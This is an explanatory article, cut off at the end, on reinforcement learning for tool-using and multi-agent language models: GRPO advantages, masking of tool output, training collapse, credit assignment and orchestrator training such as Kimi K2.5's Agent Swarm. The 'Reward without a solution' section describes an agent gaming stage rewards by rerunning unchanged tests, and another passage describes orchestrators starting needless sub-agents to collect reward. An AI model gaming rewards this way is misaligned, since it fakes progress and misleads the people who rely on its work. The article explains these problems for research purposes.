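After the imitation stage, 400 steps of this training raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 40.9% to 67.0%. The same model trained to reason in text alone reached only 40.0% after 1,080 steps. By the end, the tool-using model was writing code for about 98% of the problems. Its programs were nearly five times as long as before this stage, but its full answers had shrunk from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. It had also begun to fix its own code when it received error messages.

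Jin and colleagues skipped the imitation stage. They instructed the model how to write a search request and an answer, and based the reward only on the answer. If the model wrote neither, the program added "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and let it continue. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.431 after this training, compared with 0.276 after similar training without a search engine. An untrained model given search results for each question averaged 0.304. The model also learned to search more often as training went on.

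### Eight attempts at one question

A single reward doesn't show whether an attempt was better than usual. PPO, the algorithm in both of these experiments, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each attempt with that prediction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, does without the second network. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt gets an advantage:

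Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation + δ)

The tiny constant δ prevents division by zero. For every token the model wrote in attempt i, the training program then multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability by Aᵢ.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the other six receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each wrong one. The update makes the tokens in the two correct attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely.

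If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing about the task. The same happens if all eight succeed:

| Correct attempts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none |

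As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the exact values depend on how the program computes the standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts are correct, dividing by seven instead of eight under the square root gives 1.62 for each correct attempt and −0.54 for each wrong one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the method is biased toward questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because their small standard deviation makes the advantages larger.

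A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts fails every attempt in 99.2% of groups of eight. At a success rate of 90%, every attempt succeeds in about 43% of groups. In *ARISE*, Feng, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore favour tasks of medium difficulty. They sample each type of task with a weight of p(1 − p)², where p is the estimated pass rate for a skill in that type. The weight is highest when p is one third. A judge model also marks each attempt against a list of useful behaviours, so attempts that all fail can still get different advantages.

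The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the loss can stay near zero while the model is still learning. Verma warns readers not to take a near-zero loss as a sign that training has finished.

GRPO is simpler than PPO but can be less stable. When Jin and colleagues tried both, GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many steps. On the final tests, PPO was clearly better with one of their four models (0.431 versus 0.350), and GRPO was slightly better with the other three.

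### Why tool output stays out of the loss

Developers mask the tool output, leaving its tokens out of the loss, so that the advantage affects only tokens the model wrote. Without the mask, a correct attempt would train the model to write the search results itself, and a wrong attempt would make it less likely to write them, although it did not choose their wording.

*MaskSearch* masks search results during imitation as well as reinforcement learning. Many setups penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting weights, and Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved passages out of that penalty too.

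Masking doesn't stop a model from inventing a result during an attempt. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by stopping generation as soon as the model finishes a block of code, then adding the real output.

### Collapse over many turns

The model still reads the masked output, which can destabilise training. Xue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems with Python, without an imitation stage. Training went smoothly with one turn per problem, but with several turns the gradients spiked. The AIME 2024 score then never rose above 20.8%, compared with 22.1% for training in text alone.

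They attribute this to interpreter output, which can look very different from the text the model saw in pretraining. After reading it, the model is less sure what to write next and more often picks very unlikely tokens. Those tokens become part of the context for the next turn, which makes the problem worse. In one of their examples, the model was writing nonsense by the fourth turn.

Unlikely tokens can also cause huge updates. PPO and GRPO multiply each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A token with an old probability of 0.5 can at most double, but one with an old probability of 0.00001 can become 100 times as likely and still be rare. Both algorithms cap this ratio for attempts with a positive advantage but set no upper limit for attempts with a negative one.

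Xue and colleagues solved this by discarding every attempt with a "void turn", in which the model writes neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. This raised the AIME 2024 score to 50.5%. Masking the most unlikely tokens gave 23.3%, and masking those with the highest ratios gave 26.3%. Stopping attempts at the void turn but still training on them gave 26.1%. They attribute that score to credit assignment, because such attempts usually fail and the penalty also falls on their good early turns.

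Hao and colleagues found a different kind of collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model has to use several tools over a conversation. The model's average score fell from 3.5 to zero. It had become far too likely to produce the markers that open a tool call and end a turn, and eventually it wrote little except an opening marker followed by an end marker.

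The model could still use tools. When Hao and colleagues tested it on other tools with a call format different from the one in training, it scored 24.75, close to the original model's 26.0. With the training format, it scored zero on the same tools.

Alternating reinforcement learning with imitation prevented the collapse. Whenever all attempts at a task failed, Hao and colleagues had the model imitate a correct solution, and its score reached 20.0. Adding written comments on the strengths and mistakes of its attempts raised the score to 25.75. Imitation before reinforcement learning gave 17.25 with this model, but Qwen3-1.7B still collapsed to zero with the same training. Both models are very small and were trained on little data, so larger ones may be more stable.

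Some instability comes from the training software. *RTPO* (2026) identifies causes including attempts made with outdated weights and a mismatch between the context during an attempt and the context during training. Verma reports that the standard chat template of the model QwQ-32B produced such a mismatch, and developers had to switch to a corrected version.

### Too many calls or too few

A model can also call its tools too rarely or too often. After training, Toolformer called a tool for only 8.5% of the questions in one test when the call marker had to be its most likely next token. When Schick and colleagues let it call a tool whenever the marker was among the ten most likely tokens, it did so for every question, and its score rose from 19.3 to 26.3. They also limited it to one call per question to keep it from calling tools in an endless loop.

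The stricter rule made the model more selective. On a test of factual statements, it called a tool on 40.3% of the examples. It scored 44.3 on the rest, compared with 34.9 on the whole test without tools, so the examples it answered without a tool tended to be the easier ones. With the looser rule, it called a tool almost every time.

Rewarding only the final answer doesn't solve the problem. A correct attempt with nine calls gets the same advantage as a correct attempt with one, so nothing discourages wasted calls. Useful calls can also become less likely, as *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) explains. Take the group of eight again, and suppose the two correct attempts make two calls each, while the six wrong ones make three:

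2 × 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 3 × 0.58 ≈ −3.5

The calls get negative credit in total, even if each one returned a useful result and the mistakes came later. Models often retry after a failed call, which adds calls to attempts that are already going badly. Many training programs also average over all tokens in a batch, which gives longer attempts more weight. In the paper's measurements, this weighting turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

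When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct this way, its accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. It kept making calls, but fewer of them ran successfully. A smaller model they trained with the ReTool method increasingly answered without tools, whereas Feng and colleagues saw the opposite in their 32B model. The effect of a final-answer reward on tool use therefore seems to depend on the model and the training setup.

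The paper proposes three changes:

- If the average advantage of the calls in a group is negative, the program raises the advantage of each call token until the average is zero. In the example, it would add about 0.16, assuming all calls are equally long. Calls in correct attempts still get more credit than calls in wrong ones.
- The program compares the rewards of attempts with and without tools on the same question. It then adjusts the credit for the marker that starts a call or a direct answer.
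- The model keeps practising calls from earlier correct attempts by imitation.

Together, these changes raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 28.6% to 33.2% for a 1.5B model and from 42.6% to 46.0% for a 7B model. Removing any one change lowered the 1.5B model's score by about three points.

### Credit for single turns

These corrections adjust the credit for tool calls as a group, but they don't show which call helped. The most direct way to find out is to save the state just before a call, then run several continuations with that call and several with an alternative. If six of eight succeed with the original call and two of eight with the alternative, the call's estimated credit is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Zhang proves that such estimates are unbiased if both sets of continuations start from the same state and follow the same procedure.

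This takes a lot of compute, since sixteen continuations for each turn of a 64-turn trajectory would require 1,024 partial runs. It can also be impossible, because a training program can restore a folder of files but cannot unsend an email or return a live website to its earlier state.

The text of past attempts isn't enough to determine how a tool call affects the chance of success, because it may leave out something that affected both the call and the outcome. In Zhang's example, every recorded attempt succeeds, yet the record is consistent with the call either raising the chance of success by 50 percentage points or lowering it by 50.

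Most methods therefore use rougher estimates, which can still help. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* compares ordinary GRPO with GiGPO, which gives individual steps their own credit, in a simulated online shop called WebShop. Ordinary GRPO completed 56.8% of the tasks, GiGPO completed 65.0%, and the paper's own method completed 67.2%.

Rewarding a model at every turn can make it worse if the rewards don't match the quality of its actions. Verma reports that simple turn-level rewards made one tool-using agent up to 14 percentage points worse for this reason. After developers recalibrated the rewards, a model that had taken 56 turns without a correct action took 28 turns, all of them correct.

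Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, reward whole stages of a task as well as the outcome. Their agent first writes a plan for a software repair or a terminal task, with stages such as finding the cause, fixing it and testing the fix. Afterwards, the training system assigns each step to a stage and checks whether the stage met its goal. It uses code for simple checks and a language model as a judge for the rest. A step's reward combines the two results:

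| | Stage met its goal | Stage did not |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Task not solved | −0.8 | −1.2 |

The system uses these rewards only if none of the attempts in a group succeeded or at least 75% did. In other groups, every step gets 1 if its attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. The system then calculates advantages by comparing steps in the same stage, such as one attempt's testing with another's.

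The model can now learn from a group with no correct attempt. Suppose all eight attempts fail, but two pass the testing stage, and each attempt has one step in that stage. The rewards are −0.8 for the two that pass and −1.2 for the other six, with a mean of −1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.173. The advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, the same as when two attempts solve the whole task. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the stage reward's small size, so a wrong verdict from the judge would also get full weight in the advantages.

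The larger of the two models trained this way, with 27 billion weights, scored 77.3% on TerminalBench-2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The two models beat their starting models by an average of 9.89% across three benchmarks. That gain comes from the whole method, including the planning stage and the outcome reward.

### Reward without a solution

A model can earn a reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. This can happen even with a simple check of the final answer, since a lucky guess after a useless search earns as much as a well-researched answer. If the model often guesses right, training will reinforce the useless search too.

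Rewarding intermediate steps gives an agent more opportunities to earn rewards without doing the work. Wang and colleagues give the example of a stage that requires an agent to repeatedly try to fix a program and retest it. The agent could run the same test command several times without changing anything, and the judge might accept this as meeting the goal.

A check on every tool call is meant to prevent this. Ordinary code looks for suspicious patterns, such as immediate repetition or commands that do nothing, and a step it flags gets a reward of −1 or lower, even if the attempt solved the task. Like the stage rewards, this penalty applies only in groups where no attempt succeeded or at least 75% did. Passing the check adds no reward, so the model cannot collect rewards by making many harmless calls. But the check finds only the patterns its developers have listed, so a model could still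 learn other tricks.

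## Teaching a model to direct sub-agents

When an orchestrator delegates, its sub-agents make many of the choices that decide the outcome, but training usually starts from a single score for the whole attempt, such as 1 for a correct final answer. Suppose an orchestrator asks three sub-agents when a bridge opened. Two find the right year, the third returns a wrong year from a page about a different bridge, and the orchestrator chooses the majority answer. Because that answer is correct, simple training makes everything in the attempt more likely, including the third sub-agent's careless search. If the orchestrator had picked the wrong year, the same training would have made the two good searches less likely.

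Training all the agents at once adds another problem, because each agent adapts to behavior that the others may then change. The orchestrator might learn to write long instructions because its sub-agents keep missing details. A few updates later, the sub-agents no longer miss them, and the long instructions only take up space. Collecting more attempts reduces ordinary noise but helps less with this problem, because the older attempts came from earlier versions of the agents.

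### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot AI avoided both problems by training only one member of the team. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the method, called parallel-agent reinforcement learning, and the resulting Agent Swarm mode of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

The orchestrator has two tools for delegation. It uses `create_subagent` to define a sub-agent by a name and a system prompt, with no roles set in advance, and `assign_task` to give it a task. It can start many sub-agents at once, and each can search, browse and run code.

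During training, the sub-agents run on frozen copies of the model from an earlier stage. Their messages count as observations, like any tool output, so training reinforces or discourages only the orchestrator's tokens. If a sub-agent returns a wrong year, the orchestrator can learn to give clearer instructions or check the result. Freezing the sub-agents also keeps the orchestrator's environment stable, except for a planned switch from small sub-agents, which need less compute, to larger ones later in training.

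One of the team's demonstrations used 24 hours of recorded video game play, split into 32 files. The orchestrator started 32 sub-agents, one per file, to list the main events and the moments when the player gained a level. It read their reports, started nine more sub-agents to extract short clips, and built a web page from the results. An instruction file had told it to use parallel sub-agents for large videos, so it did not decide to delegate entirely on its own.

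### Serial collapse and pointless sub-agents

An orchestrator that has never practised delegation will often divide a task badly, so its attempts fail more often when it delegates than when it works alone. Training then makes delegation rarer, which leaves fewer examples to learn from. The orchestrator ends up doing everything itself even though it could run sub-agents in parallel, which the Kimi team calls serial collapse. Training has the same shortage of examples when a model calls a calculator only once in a thousand attempts.

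To prevent this, the reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The reward has three parts. The first, r_parallel, keeps the orchestrator experimenting with delegation by rewarding it for starting sub-agents. On its own, r_parallel encourages what the team calls spurious parallelism, where the orchestrator can collect the reward by starting many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly. The second part, r_finish, therefore rewards the subtasks that sub-agents complete. The last part, r_perf, measures how well the attempt solved the task.

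The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training. The team doesn't publish the starting values or the schedule, so the table below uses made-up weights of 0.2 and assumes each part of the reward lies between 0 and 1.

| Attempt | Reward early in training | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone, right answer | 1.0 | 1 |
| Delegates, all subtasks finished, right answer | 1.4 | 1 |
| Delegates, all subtasks finished, wrong answer | 0.4 | 0 |
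| Delegates, no subtask finished, wrong answer | 0.2 | 0 |
| Works alone, wrong answer | 0.0 | 0 |

Trivial subtasks are easy to finish, so r_finish alone cannot rule out pointless delegation. In this example, an orchestrator could still earn 0.4 by delegating trivial subtasks, even if its answer is wrong. That incentive disappears only when the weights reach zero.

At that point a correct solo attempt earns the same reward as a correct delegated one. The orchestrator then keeps delegating only if doing so helps it succeed, and the team chose training tasks where it does. Some require searching many independent sources, some require following several lines of reasoning before combining them, and others involve long documents or many downloads. The prompts don't include an instruction to work in parallel, but a single agent would struggle to finish within the step limit.

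### Critical steps

How the training program counts those steps matters a great deal. If it added up the steps of every agent, dividing the work would save nothing. The Kimi team instead counts critical steps, which estimate how long a user would wait:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

The sum runs over the stages t of an attempt. In each stage, the orchestrator takes S_main steps, usually one, and may start a group of sub-agents that work at the same time. The stage lasts until the slowest sub-agent finishes, so only the largest S_sub counts.

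Take a single stage in which four sub-agents have 40 steps of work between them:

| Steps taken by the four sub-agents | Total steps, with the orchestrator's one | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 41 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| 37, 1, 1, 1 | 41 | 1 + 37 = 38 |

A single agent would need 40 critical steps to do the same work. With four sub-agents, the even split cuts that by almost three quarters, while the uneven split saves only two steps. A limit on critical steps therefore encourages the orchestrator to divide the work evenly.

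Critical steps measure waiting time but not token use. If a fifth sub-agent took ten steps and found nothing, the even split would still take 11 critical steps, so the measure would neither reward nor penalize the extra sub-agent.

### What the swarm gained

The Kimi team compared Agent Swarm with the same model working alone on three benchmarks. BrowseComp requires finding facts that are hard to find on the web. WideSearch requires collecting large sets of facts and is scored by F1. The third, an internal benchmark, covers broad searches, bulk downloads, reading over 100 documents, and writing texts of more than 100,000 words.

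| Benchmark | One agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Internal benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The BrowseComp gain of 17.8 points overstates what the swarm adds. In the single-agent run that scored 60.6%, any attempt that outgrew the context window counted as a failure. When the harness instead discarded the history each time it got too long, a single agent scored 74.9%. That crude fix accounts for 14.3 of the 17.8 points. The swarm was also allowed many steps on this benchmark, up to 15 for the orchestrator and 100 for each sub-agent. The largest remaining gain, on the internal benchmark, comes from tasks that the team designed to reward parallel work.

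The saving in time is clearer. On WideSearch, the swarm reached an F1 score of 30% three times as fast as one agent and a score of 70% about 4.5 times as fast. The single agent took roughly four times as long to reach 70% as to reach 30%. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, these figures are based on critical steps, and the saving translates into wall-clock time up to 4.5 times shorter. The announcement also reports an 80% reduction in total running time in the company's internal tests.

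These comparisons show what a trained orchestrator with sub-agents can do, but not how much the training contributed, because a strong model may gain from the delegation tools alone. In a different harness, and without extra training for it, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on BrowseComp rose from 67.4% to 75.3% when it could start sub-agents, and Qwen3.8-Max's rose from 63.2% to 72.3%.

According to Kimi, K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey by Zhang (2026), gives limits of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for K2.5's successor, Kimi K2.6. These are the product's operating limits. An orchestrator trained with teams of one size may do worse with teams of another, which the survey lists as an understudied problem.

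### Training the sub-agents too

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that freezing the sub-agents also has drawbacks. Frozen sub-agents never get better at searching or reporting, and they cannot adapt to the requests that the orchestrator learns to write. If a developer uses the updated model in both roles after training, the orchestrator also has to direct sub-agents that behave differently from the ones it had during training.

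LEAD-RL trains the orchestrator and sub-agents together. It uses the same weights for all of them, with different instructions for each. The system makes four attempts at every question, and each attempt receives a reward based only on its final answer. The training program uses these rewards to calculate a group-relative advantage for each attempt, as it would when training a single tool user. The orchestrator receives this advantage unchanged.

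For the sub-agents, another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, first judges each report. It sees the question, the correct answer, the request, the report and the evidence the sub-agent found, but not the orchestrator's final answer. A report is helpful if it gives accurate, supported information that advances the search, for example by ruling out a plausible wrong candidate. It is harmful if it makes a confident claim that would mislead the orchestrator. All other reports are neutral, including correct guesses without evidence and any report that the judge rates with confidence below 0.8.

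The verdict then decides whether the team's advantage A reaches the sub-agent:

- helpful: max(A, 0)
- neutral: A
- harmful: min(A, 0)

If one of the four attempts is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and the other three get −0.58. The sub-agents' advantages are then:

| Report | In the correct attempt | In a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1.73 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Harmful | 0 | −0.58 |

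In the bridge example, the careless search would no longer be rewarded when the team succeeds. The two good searches would no longer be penalized when the team fails, but they wouldn't be rewarded either. The program also divides each sub-agent's advantage by the number of sub-agents in the attempt whose advantage isn't zero. With four such sub-agents, each would get 0.43 instead of 1.73, so starting more of them doesn't produce a larger update.

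Wu and colleagues compared four versions of Ling-3-Flash, a model with 124 billion weights, on BrowseComp. The three kinds of reinforcement learning they tested all started from the same model, which had first learned by imitation.

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only, sub-agents frozen | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
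| Both roles, same credit for all | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

Both simpler kinds of reinforcement learning left the model less accurate than it was before training. When all the agents received the same credit, the proportion of helpful reports also fell by about six percentage points, as one would expect if training rewarded bad reports and punished good ones.

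LEAD-RL raised the score by only one percentage point. Imitation had raised it far more, from the 58.0% that the original Ling-3-Flash scored in the same harness, which was slightly below its 59.0% without sub-agents. LEAD-RL had a larger effect on the number of critical steps, which fell by 39.5% even though the reward did not penalize length. Wu and colleagues suggest that when reports are more reliable, the orchestrator has fewer mistakes to correct by searching again, but they did not measure this. The rise in helpful reports is weaker evidence because the judge that labelled them in the test was also used in training.

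The second row isn't a full test of Kimi's method either, because Wu and colleagues froze the sub-agents but rewarded only the final answer, leaving out the temporary rewards for delegation. Their results are better evidence for filtering credit when sub-agents learn than for freezing being a mistake. The filter also needs questions with known answers and a judge that can recognise good research, which limits where developers can use it.

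### Clones that share weights

In *General learned delegation by clones*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to start copies of itself and give them parts of a problem. In their method, SELFCEST, the main run and all its clones have the same weights and learn from the same reward.

Because the clones share the weights being trained, their tokens belong in the policy gradient along with the main run's. The whole team's work counts as one trajectory τ, with a single reward R(τ). Giving every clone the same credit keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, even when some clones contributed nothing. But it adds noise, because training makes a clone's useless text more or less likely depending on what the rest of the team did.

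A more exact measure would be the difference a clone made:

Dᵢ = R(τ) − R(τ without clone i's work)

To compute it, the training program would have to remove the clone's reply and run everything that came afterwards again, including any later clones. Li and colleagues considered this too expensive, so they tried three rough substitutes, each with four training runs:

- The first ignores any clone that fails to return a readable final answer. The best run reached an accuracy of 86%.
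- The second reduces a clone's credit gradually, according to faults such as a missing end marker or a cut-off reply. The best run reached 73%.
- The third gives credit only if the clone's answer appears in the main run's final reasoning. This seems closest to measuring a contribution, but its best run reached only 40%. The main run sometimes wrote the same content by coincidence, and the clone then got credit for it.

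In five of the eight runs without a filter, the model ended up worse than before training and lost much of its ability to call tools. In the other three, it learned something, but its reward dropped suddenly at times. The filter that worked best introduces a bias because it drops clones based on what they wrote, but here the gain in stability outweighed the bias.

When clones share the same credit, much of it can be wrong. In one attempt, the main run started eight clones for a long calculation. Seven did their parts correctly and the last one got the final sum wrong, so all eight received a negative advantage. This did little damage, because the other three attempts in the group had divided the problem in almost the same way and succeeded. With three right answers and one wrong one, the advantages are 0.58 three times and −1.73 once. For a subtask that clones did correctly in all four attempts,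 these add up to zero. The faulty sum occurred only in the failed attempt, so its negative advantage was not cancelled. Errors in shared credit can therefore cancel out when attempts resemble each other, which is probably less common in open-ended web research than in arithmetic.

The reward in SELFCEST is 1 for a correct answer, minus penalties for length. One penalty applies to the main run and another to the longest clone, so the reward favors dividing work evenly, as with critical steps. If the longest clone writes 1,024 tokens, twice the length allowed without penalty, the team's reward falls by about 0.13.

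Early in training, the model sometimes started as many clones as it could. For an expression with five operations, it started one clone for the first operation, another for the first two, and so on up to all five. The last two clones ran out of tokens, and the main run started a new clone that continued from the third clone's result. This behavior disappeared as training went on.

Li and colleagues trained the model on a mixture of arithmetic and competition mathematics. The numbers in brackets are average tokens per problem:

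| Test | Original model | SELFCEST |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 68% (2,028) | 83% (1,705) |
| MATH-Hard | 50% (1,124) | 57% (932) |
| AIME | 47% (3,928) | 47% (1,850) |

On AIME, the trained model matched the original using less than half the tokens. But the version of Qwen3-4B that its developers trained to reason at length scores 81% on AIME, so delegation did not replace long reasoning. The easy arithmetic was important for learning to delegate. When trained on AIME problems alone, the model scored 30% after one pass through the data and 39% after seven.

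In a separate test on the MuSiQue benchmark, where questions require combining facts from several documents, the model's accuracy rose from 35% to 51%. The setup forced the model to use clones to read the documents, so the result shows that it learned what to ask for, not when to delegate.

### Comparing plans from the same point

None of these filters measures whether the orchestrator was right to delegate. Zhang's survey points out that this is hard to measure because, once the orchestrator has started a sub-agent, nobody sees how the attempt would have gone without it. A decision not to start one is just as hard to judge.

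Branching, which can also measure the value of a single tool call, comes closer. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train an orchestrator while the sub-agents stay frozen. The orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, or milestone, plans subtasks for it, and sees the results before choosing the next one. The training program picks some of these decisions, keeps everything that came before each one, and has the orchestrator decide again and continue to the end of the task. Because the alternatives at each decision share a history, they differ only in the decision and what followed from it.

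If n continuations follow a decision and k of them succeed, the reward is the estimated probability that the decision is better than one with no successes in n tries. A decision with no successes gets 0.5, one success in one try gives 0.83, two in four give 0.92, and four in four give more than 0.99. The reward is therefore higher when there is more evidence of success. A separate reward favours the alternative that cost less from that point on. On seven benchmarks, the trained orchestrator beat the strongest competing method by 0.7 to 3.8 points. Like other kinds of branching, the method needs many extra runs.

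### Training among peers at OpenAI

In these experiments, one run directs the others. OpenAI has also trained models to work with other agents as peers. Its researcher Noam Brown, who earlier built systems that play poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy, described some of this work in podcast interviews in 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI summarises those interviews.

In June 2025, Brown had compared AI systems to cavemen, because they worked in isolation and had nothing like a civilisation to build on. Attempts to make them cooperate had not worked well, and he thought the field relied too much on methods that needed careful human guidance. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) made a similar argument that August. Its example was Anthropic's Claude Research, where a handwritten prompt fixed the sub-agents' roles and how many to start. Epoch AI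 expected developers to replace such rules with training, and thought they could announce models trained to coordinate within a year or two.

By the autumn of 2026, according to Brown, OpenAI was sometimes training its models in environments with other agents. The models have tools for messaging each other, and the training encourages them to reach goals together. He called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. They also tended to keep working by themselves. This seems related to serial collapse, although Kimi's orchestrator was in charge of sub-agents, while these models were working with equals.

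Brown attributed the improvement mainly to more general and capable models. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in September, but Brown said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and gave most of it to the model itself.

That account doesn't explain how OpenAI rewards a team, how it divides credit among the members, or whether they all learn at once. Zhang's survey found a similar gap in May 2026. The public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describe how their agents run in parallel, but not whether either company uses reinforcement learning to train the coordination. Brown has since confirmed that OpenAI trains models in settings with other agents, but did not publish a method that others could repeat. Kimi K2.5 was the survey's clearest public example of a trained orchestrator in a commercial product.

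### Learning when to stop

Zhang divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to start a sub-agent, which one to give a task to, what to tell it, how to combine the results, and when to stop. In a survey of 84 papers, systems and benchmarks up to May 4, 2026, Zhang found training methods for the first four, but none that explicitly trained the decision to stop. Orchestrators stopped when an outside check accepted the answer or when they reached a fixed number of steps. Zhang also found no method that gives credit for deciding not to start a sub-agent.

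Stopping is a trade-off between the chance of a better answer and the cost of another round. Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, put that trade-off into the reward. On each turn, their orchestrator either answers, which ends the attempt, or hands out more subtasks to frozen models. A correct answer earns

R = 1 − 0.1 × c

where c is the cost of the attempt on a scale from 0 to 1. A wrong answer earns at most 0.1, so the orchestrator cannot do well by giving up cheaply.

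Suppose another round would raise c from 0.3 to 0.5, lowering the reward for a correct answer from 0.97 to 0.95. If the orchestrator already has an 80% chance of being right, the extra round is worthwhile only if it raises that chance to at least about 81.7%, ignoring the small reward for wrong answers. Training doesn't calculate this threshold, but it favours attempts that stop when another round wouldn't reach it. The orchestrator, a model with 7 billion weights, averaged 77.0% over 13 benchmarks, roughly 16% above the best competing workflow. Those results reflect the whole system, including its choice among models of very different prices, so they don't show how much of the gain came from learning when to stop.

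*E3-ORCH*, from September 2026, also lets the orchestrator choose between another milestone and a final answer. But its training gives credit directly to milestones and plans, and the orchestrator learns when to end only as a side effect.

*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (July 2026) trains the stopping decision most directly. It first trains an orchestrator and freezes it, then runs it on the training questions and lets every agent call finish, even if an earlier result was already good enough. This reveals what the later calls added, which is normally unknown. At each point k where a call finishes, the method computes a value Δₖ for stopping there instead of running everything. Δₖ is positive if the answer was already right, because the remaining calls only added delay, and negative if a later call corrected a mistake.

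A separate controller learns to predict Δₖ from the work done so far, and at run time it decides after each call whether to continue. This begins to close the gap that Zhang found, but the controller learns from a completed set of runs after the orchestrator's training is over, so the orchestrator never learns to plan for being stopped early.

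## When delegation is worth its cost

A team of agents can reach the same result sooner than one agent, get a better result with the same amount of computation, or reach a result that one agent would not reach at all. A higher score for the team doesn't show which of these it achieved, because a team usually uses more computation than one agent, and extra computation often helps on its own. A fair test compares the team with one agent that works longer, or with several agents that work separately and submit only their best result, using the same total computation.

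Researchers count that budget in different ways, including model calls, written tokens, hours of running time and dollars. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) uses one of the stricter methods, a cap on all the tokens that a system's agents write in one attempt, including hidden reasoning, tool requests and messages to each other. It also describes an earlier comparison that gave a single agent and a team about 4,800 reasoning tokens each per trial on average. The single agent took 7.2 turns and the team took 27.7. Because a model rereads its context on every turn, two systems can write the same number of tokens and still cost different amounts to run.

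### Tasks where one agent does as well

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent and the teams had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes to reason before it answers. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, while the best team design, a debate, averaged 38.0%. Teams were ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning.

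Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that team members pass on after reading C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising C can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. An ideal single agent could also write the same messages itself and then answer exactly as the team would, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the team's.

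Real models fall short of this ideal because they use long contexts badly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with single agents where that problem is severe. The argument also requires that the sub-agents' reports, M, come only from the single agent's context, C. If sub-agents search different websites, their reports contain evidence that was never in C, and the inequality can't be used to predict whether the team or the single agent should do better.

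*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent on tasks that require taking actions. Its main benchmark was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, with at most 30 steps per task. In the team, a planner set a goal every few steps, an executor chose each action, and a critic wrote a correction when progress stalled. The single agent was an executor working alone. Every role used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with frozen weights.

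An automatic search improved the prompts for both the single agent and the team, using the same total number of model calls for each. The single agent then solved 101 of 134 tasks, up from 88 with no added prompt, and the team solved 103. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed and failed seven that the single agent solved, a difference that chance easily explains. Within the team, the planner's advice changed the executor's action only 14% of the time.

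The team and the single agent had equal budgets only during the prompt search. In the test itself, the team did not clearly outperform the single agent, even though it made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent made 18.0. On 80 tasks in the simulated shop WebShop, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, a difference that could also be due to chance. These samples are too small to rule out a difference of a few percentage points, and a stronger model might make better use of a planner.

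### Ten teams of ten

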